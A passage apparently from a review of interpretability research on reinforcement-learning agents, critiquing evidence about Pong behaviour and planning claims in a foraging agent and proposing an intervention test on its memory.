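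The same checks would also be useful in Pong. According to the summary, a high score in Pong, unlike in the foraging task, is enough to infer that the agent can return the ball consistently. The frozen-opponent results show that this inference holds only for the ordinary game. Comparing where the paddle waits while the ball is flying away, how early it starts to move, and which shots it misses would help to reveal differences between an account and the network it describes.

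The researchers also trained a decoder on the foraging agent's memory, and it predicted the agent's position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. This is weaker evidence of planning than they believe, because anyone who knows that the agent is walking straight towards a remembered patch can also predict its position, whether or not the agent has worked out a route. They also gave the agent an extra training objective, to keep track of its own position, which may make positions easier to decode. A stronger test would be to overwrite the decoded future position in the memory with a different one and check whether the agent's path over the next 50 steps bends towards it.
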